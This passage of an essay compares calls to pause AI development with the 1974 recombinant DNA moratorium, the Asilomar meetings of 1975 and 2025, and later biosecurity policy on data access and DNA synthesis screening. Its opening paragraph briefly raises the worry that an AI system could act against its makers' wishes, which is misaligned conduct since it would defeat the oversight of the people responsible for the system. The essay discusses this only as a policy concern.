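These warnings make the comparison with 1974 stronger than it was in 2023, since the people doing the work are now among those raising the alarm. They also weaken Rogers's suggestion that there would be "plenty of time". He argued that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it became conscious, which he thought would take much longer than a few decades. But the employees were worried about control, and a system does not need to be conscious to act against its makers' wishes.

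Berg and his co-signatories, however, asked for a halt and observed it themselves. The AI employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing progress, because they thought the world did not yet have them. They wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the tools before the government became involved.

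Containment also let the biologists end their halt before they knew how dangerous the work was. The closest equivalent for AI would be to use a powerful model only inside the company that made it, which staff were debating in November. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If that is right, AI companies would need either better evidence about the danger or a new method of control to end a pause.

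Events in 2026 also prompted new appeals to the biologists' example. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a report for American public radio, asked whether AI leaders could follow it. He described a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. A day later, KASU carried a similar item from another programme, *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026). The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft likens AI to recombinant DNA in bacteria and calls it "too dangerous to let loose" in *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, a set of slides that cites papers from 2026. His comparison fits the 1974 moratorium better than the Asilomar conference, which allowed most of the work to resume.

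Others doubted that the companies' new attitude would lead to a slowdown. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported one expert's view that an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Both arguments concern bargaining between rivals with a great deal to lose, a problem the biologists of 1974 faced only mildly.

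### Who had the standing to decide

Even a halt that works can be illegitimate if the wrong people set its terms. The Future of Life Institute wrote in the pause letter that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Asilomar fails the same test because the scientists who met there were unelected and many of them wanted to do the experiments under discussion.

In *Taking responsibility*, an essay in *Science* for the fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this approach has done lasting damage. He writes that scientists who govern themselves may win the public's acquiescence and keep their autonomy for a time, but that the eventual result has been "reactive distrust". The angry meetings that followed the conference support his argument, but the later calm and Congress's failure to pass any of the bills it considered count against it. The controversy over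 genetically modified food in the 1990s supports him better, because scientists' assurances about safety did not answer objections to the commercial and social effects.

Blue and Hogan apply the criticism to FLI. They argue that experts who follow the Asilomar model define a technology's risks in technical terms and leave the public to react. In 2000, many of the original organisers met again with ethicists, lawyers and historians and reached a related conclusion. The group agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become polarised and commercial interests had created conflicts.

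Blue and Hogan find the same attitude in the pause letter's hope to "give society a chance to adapt" to AI, as though adapting were all society could do. They also argue that FLI's approach strengthens the industry's control. The letter partly supports this, since it assigned the safety protocols to "AI labs and independent experts" and included no public hearing or vote. But FLI also asked for government regulation and liability for harm, and a pause would have cost the leading companies money, though it might have helped their competitors. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had set up his own AI company the month the letter came out, a conflict of interest similar to the one created by Stanford's patent application.

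The public took a larger part in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In June 1976 the city council questioned scientists about recombinant DNA research at a crowded hearing, where one protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" The council temporarily banned the riskier experiments and appointed a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. After months of study, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some added safeguards, and the city made these rules law in early 1977. Unlike the federal guidelines, the law applied to companies as well as universities.

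The historian Luis Campos revisited the hearing in "Recombining Representation", a 2026 essay in *Science*. According to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, he sees familiar patterns in how people weigh the promise and risks of new technologies, including AI. The university adds that the board's policies helped make Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would have drawn companies there anyway, but the rules did not drive the industry away. The hearings are now the subject of a play, and *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (LeMoult, 2026) reports that people regard them as a model of public participation in science.

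Cambridge is a better precedent than Asilomar for the letter's demand about who should decide. Its citizens needed only about as long as FLI's proposed pause to learn the subject and write workable rules. But the city council had authority over the laboratories in Cambridge, and the two universities could not easily move. An AI company can train its next model in another state or country, so a local board could not enforce a pause on it.

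## The 2025 anniversary meeting and what it said about AI

The complaint that scientists had kept everyone else out in 1975 shaped the plans for the fiftieth anniversary. About 300 people met at Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025 for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Luis Campos, the Rice University historian, and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, organised it with the Science History Institute in Philadelphia. Cobb, who took part and wrote about the meeting, describes participants from six continents, including social scientists, policymakers, artists, members of Indigenous peoples, and activists for and against genetically modified crops. A fifth of the participants were early-career researchers. Many of these researchers had not been born in 1975, according to Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology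 remain* (2025).

The organisers divided the programme into five themes:

- pathogen research and biological weapons
- AI and biotechnology
- synthetic cells, including "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life
- the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory
- the public's part in developing biotechnology, and who benefits from it

The AI theme covered AI as a tool for biologists, such as models that analyse genomes or design new molecules, and what a malicious person might do with such a tool. There is no sign that anyone proposed a halt to AI in general. Cobb's long report mentions no such proposal, and neither does *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (Kosmehl, 2025), although Kosmehl, from the campaign group Save Our Seeds, looked for restraint and was disappointed. The meeting therefore neither endorsed nor rejected the 2023 pause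 letter's request.

### Three versions of 1975

Campos opened the meeting with three rival accounts of the 1975 conference, which *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) summarises. In the first, scientists governed themselves responsibly. In the second, they disrupted their own research for no good reason. In the third, an elite shut out the public to escape regulation.

The Future of Life Institute relied on the first account when it cited Asilomar in its FAQ. James Watson already held the second in 1975, and the safety record since then has made it more plausible. David Baltimore's view of the conference beforehand is evidence for the third. In 1974 he described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses" that he was sure would constrain researchers too much, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

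These accounts are at least partly compatible, because the organisers of 1975 could have sincerely feared an accident and also wanted to keep the government away. Campos suggested that his audience take another "spirit" from 1975, that of people arguing face to face. He did not ask them to choose between the accounts.

### Entreaties instead of a closing statement

The 1975 conference had one subject and ended with a vote. The 2025 meeting covered too many subjects for a vote, and participants soon found that they could not agree even on one position paper for each theme. Instead, they drafted nearly 30 outline statements, then spent three months revising them online.

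The organisers called these statements "entreaties", meaning earnest requests for consideration, so that people could sign without agreeing with every word. They published an entreaty if at least a tenth of the attendees, or about 30 people, signed it. Twenty-seven met this threshold, which was low compared with the 90% support required for the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. An entreaty's publication shows that a substantial group wanted others to consider it, but is weak evidence of what the other attendees thought. Two entreaties on the use of biotechnology in nature conservation simply laid out the arguments on both sides.

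Some participants found the result too loose. Richard Roberts, a molecular biologist and Nobel laureate who had also attended in 1975, said he was "a bit disappointed" because he had seen no clear agenda, according to a *Science* news report quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*. Cobb is more forgiving and regards the entreaties as beginnings. The format let people make detailed proposals about AI, a divisive subject, that a single closing statement might have left out.

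### The entreaty on AI

Entreaty 3.1, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* (Bromberg and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed of the 27 entreaties, according to Cobb. More than 100 researchers endorsed it, over three times the number required. Its leaders were the biomedical informatics researcher Yana Bromberg of Emory University, the bioengineer Russ Altman of Stanford and the microbiologist Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan.

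Bromberg and colleagues expect AI to speed up beneficial discoveries in biology, and think this will be among its deepest contributions to society. They also warn that AI could make accidents more likely and help people do deliberate harm, for instance by developing biological weapons. They call for technical safeguards, regulations and incentives to follow them, and for countries to align their rules. But they concede that many of the safeguards under discussion do not exist yet or lack adequate testing.

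One proposal is a set of "data access levels" modelled on biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories take with dangerous organisms, which derive partly from the containment rules of 1975. Fewer people could use riskier material, and they would face more checks. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes the levels as a way of sorting AI models by risk, though some of those who endorsed the entreaty later applied the idea to the models' training data.

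The comparison with laboratory containment is limited. The biologists of 1975 hoped to use strains that could not survive and spread if they escaped, but a copied file works as well outside the laboratory as inside it. The entreaty acknowledged that access levels would not be enough and called for combining them with encryption, checks on users' credentials, warnings about users who raise concern, and watermarks, hidden marks that help trace a leaked file to its source. The working group on data access gave an example of a safeguard that did not last. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out data on viruses that infect people, but within a month of its publication an outside user had put such data back.

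The entreaty also covers the step from a computer design to a physical molecule. Biologists commonly order custom-made DNA from companies, which can screen each order for dangerous sequences before filling it. Screening for known threats may miss a harmful molecule that AI has designed from scratch, so the drafters asked for "AI-resilient" methods that could also recognise new threats. They also suggested a confidential log of orders with "selective revelation", which would let investigators see the details only when they have grounds to.

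A second working group, on governance and risk, wanted different rules for accessing data, for building the algorithm, for synthesizing molecules and for the product's final use, since each stage carries its own risks. This resembles the approach of 1975, when scientists matched precautions to types of experiment instead of ruling on the whole field. Under the group's proposal, a developer could fail a check at one stage without anyone having to stop AI research.

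Participants disagreed a good deal about AI, despite the number of endorsements. Bromberg said that some expected AI to cure diseases nobody had treated before, while others were "saying that we're going to blow up the world". Russ Altman doubted that AI would help anyone make a biological weapon, because there were "way easier ways to wreak havoc". Kosmehl met people who thought AI was hype and others who already used it in their laboratories. A small group opposed any regulation. The organisers had planned four working groups on AI, but only two met.

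### Why mirror life was easier

Participants came much closer to agreeing on a limit for mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. DNA is right-handed and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which evolved to recognise ordinary microbes. Before the meeting, a group of scientists including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had called for a moratorium on creating such a bacterium.

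Wain-Hobson reports wide support at Asilomar for "red lines" around mirror life and biological weapons, but no consensus on AI. The support for limiting mirror life did not extend to a ban. According to Cobb, participants discussed both a ban and responsible use, and rejected the idea that mirror life was inevitable. Later in 2025, speakers at the US National Academies called the discussion productive but warned that existing rules could not prevent, detect or respond to mirror life.

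Agreement on mirror life was easier partly because nobody had to give up much. Mirror life was still "completely hypothetical" that autumn, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025). No company sold it, and only a few laboratories had worked towards it. Scientists could also keep studying individual mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs, without building a whole organism. By contrast, participants were already using AI in their laboratories, and one researcher told the meeting that it would play a part in 90% of biotechnology development within a decade.

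Mirror life was also a more specific hazard. Its opponents can name what nobody should make and explain how it might cause a disaster. The danger of a biological AI model depends on its training data, its users and whether they can turn its output into a working organism, and the same model might help design a vaccine. Wain-Hobson adds that leading researchers had already made the case against mirror life in *Science*, and that NIH had taken no position that scientists might hesitate to contradict.

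Cobb concludes from this that society should debate whether to develop a technology before it becomes "a commercial reality", because once large financial interests are involved it is too late to do much. He thinks this has already happened with AI, and that little can be done to regulate it until the damage becomes overwhelming.

That is too pessimistic about regulation. Governments imposed strict safety rules on aviation and medicines after both had become established industries. Cobb's argument is stronger if the aim is to stop a technology altogether, but commerce is not the only obstacle. He notes that gain-of-function research on viruses has no commercial implications. The organisers had marked it for discussion, yet participants hardly talked about it. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of the research, finds it telling that they agreed on a danger perhaps ten years away and avoided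 one already in laboratory freezers. Virologists may have no products to sell, but their grants and careers depend on such work, and it is easiest to agree on a limit before anyone relies on the work for profit or a living.

### Disputes over who took part

On 24 February, during the meeting, GMWatch reported that 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed a statement rejecting the meeting's legitimacy. They called it a "closed-door event" that served people with something to gain from biotechnology. GMWatch also reported that several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied to attend but were not admitted. The signatories wanted governments to regulate biotechnology on the precautionary principle, which favours restricting a technology when its harms are uncertain but could be serious. They listed the combination of AI and genetic engineering among future threats.

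The organisers had expected such criticism. Campos told participants that he and his colleagues had assembled them partly to grapple with the failings of 1975, and Endy said they had deliberately brought in younger people from all over the world. Their guest list was much broader than Paul Berg's for the first conference, and it included critics. Kosmehl herself attended on a grant. But she found that most participants worked in biotechnology and had trained in the United States, and that those from poorer countries had no part in designing the working groups. The broader guest list also did not resolve the statement's main objection, that the organisers still chose who came and what they discussed.

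Imperiale, who helped lead the AI theme, accepts part of the criticism. He told NPR that it was right to gather the experts in 1975, when very few people did such work and could keep it more or less under control. Now the tools are cheap and widespread, and he believes researchers should not be the only ones with a say. This weakens the case for using even an improved Asilomar as a model for AI.

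Politics also affected how frankly people could speak about risk. The Trump administration was cutting research budgets, and Paul Friedrichs, who had run President Biden's office for pandemic preparedness, urged those drafting statements to "highlight the promise of these technologies". Wain-Hobson calls this irresponsible. Kosmehl also found that discussions of safety could turn into talk of how to win over ministers with success stories. Scientists in 2025 feared losing their funding as well as the regulatory constraints that had worried scientists in 1975.

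The meeting reached no consensus on AI, but the organisers had designed it to allow disagreement. That is a fair answer to the charge that it failed, though the meeting left others to turn proposals into rules.

### From the entreaty to Congress

Researchers developed the idea of access levels first. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological dangers, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (NTI, 2026). It sorts tools by risk and describes how a provider might verify that a user is legitimate.

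A month later, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) proposed restrictions on a narrow set of pathogen data, presenting them as an expansion of the entreaty. Imperiale and Russ Altman were among the co-authors, so Altman supported precautions despite his doubts about AI and biological weapons.

A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five "Biosecurity Data Levels". The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest is for data that could teach a model how viruses might become more dangerous than their natural forms. To work with the most sensitive data, approved scientists would run their programs on a secure computer system. They could take away results that had passed a check, but could not download the data.

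The focus on data responds to the weakness that the Evo 2 case exposed. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of both papers, told Axios for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that she was concerned about models trained on DNA, not ordinary chatbots. Some developers voluntarily leave out data on viruses, but anyone can add it later if it is freely available online. However, the proposal covers newly created data and cannot withdraw what scientists have already published. Bloomfield and colleagues also admit that they assume a close link between the type of data and the abilities a model acquires. If models can learn dangerous skills from less sensitive data, the levels will need revision.

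Restricting data access could also harm public health by slowing the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, raises this problem. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That should help once officials have recognised the outbreak, but in the first days, when scientists most need to compare data, somebody would still have to decide that the exception applied.

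Screening of DNA orders attracted more powerful supporters. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and dozens of scientists and policy experts signed an open letter to American legislators, organised by two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation. They warned that AI might weaken the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once*, they wanted a law requiring suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences, confirm that customers are legitimate and keep records that investigators could use.

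These requests closely match the entreaty's section on synthesis, though the idea of screening is older than both. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the executives were asking Congress to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA. This would demand little of the AI companies, since the duty would fall on the suppliers and no AI company would have to delay a model. Screening may still be the most useful of the entreaty's proposals, because a design is harmless until somebody makes it, and DNA orders are easier to monitor than files. But the letter shows that rival companies can agree on a safeguard that other businesses would have to carry out, which is much easier than agreeing to stop their own work.

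By August, screening in the United States had moved from voluntary industry practice to government policy and proposed legislation, with support from both parties. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes this to national security concerns, biosecurity incidents and industry support. She warns that deadlock in Congress could still delay a law, and that companies might gain too much influence over the rules. Among other measures, she recommends using the government's power as a buyer of DNA, much as NIH used its grants to enforce the 1975 recommendations. Foreign suppliers that wanted American customers would then have a reason to screen their orders too.

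In September, OpenAI endorsed three further bills, the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act, according to CINA Radio's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026). A week earlier, the company said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements for AI itself.
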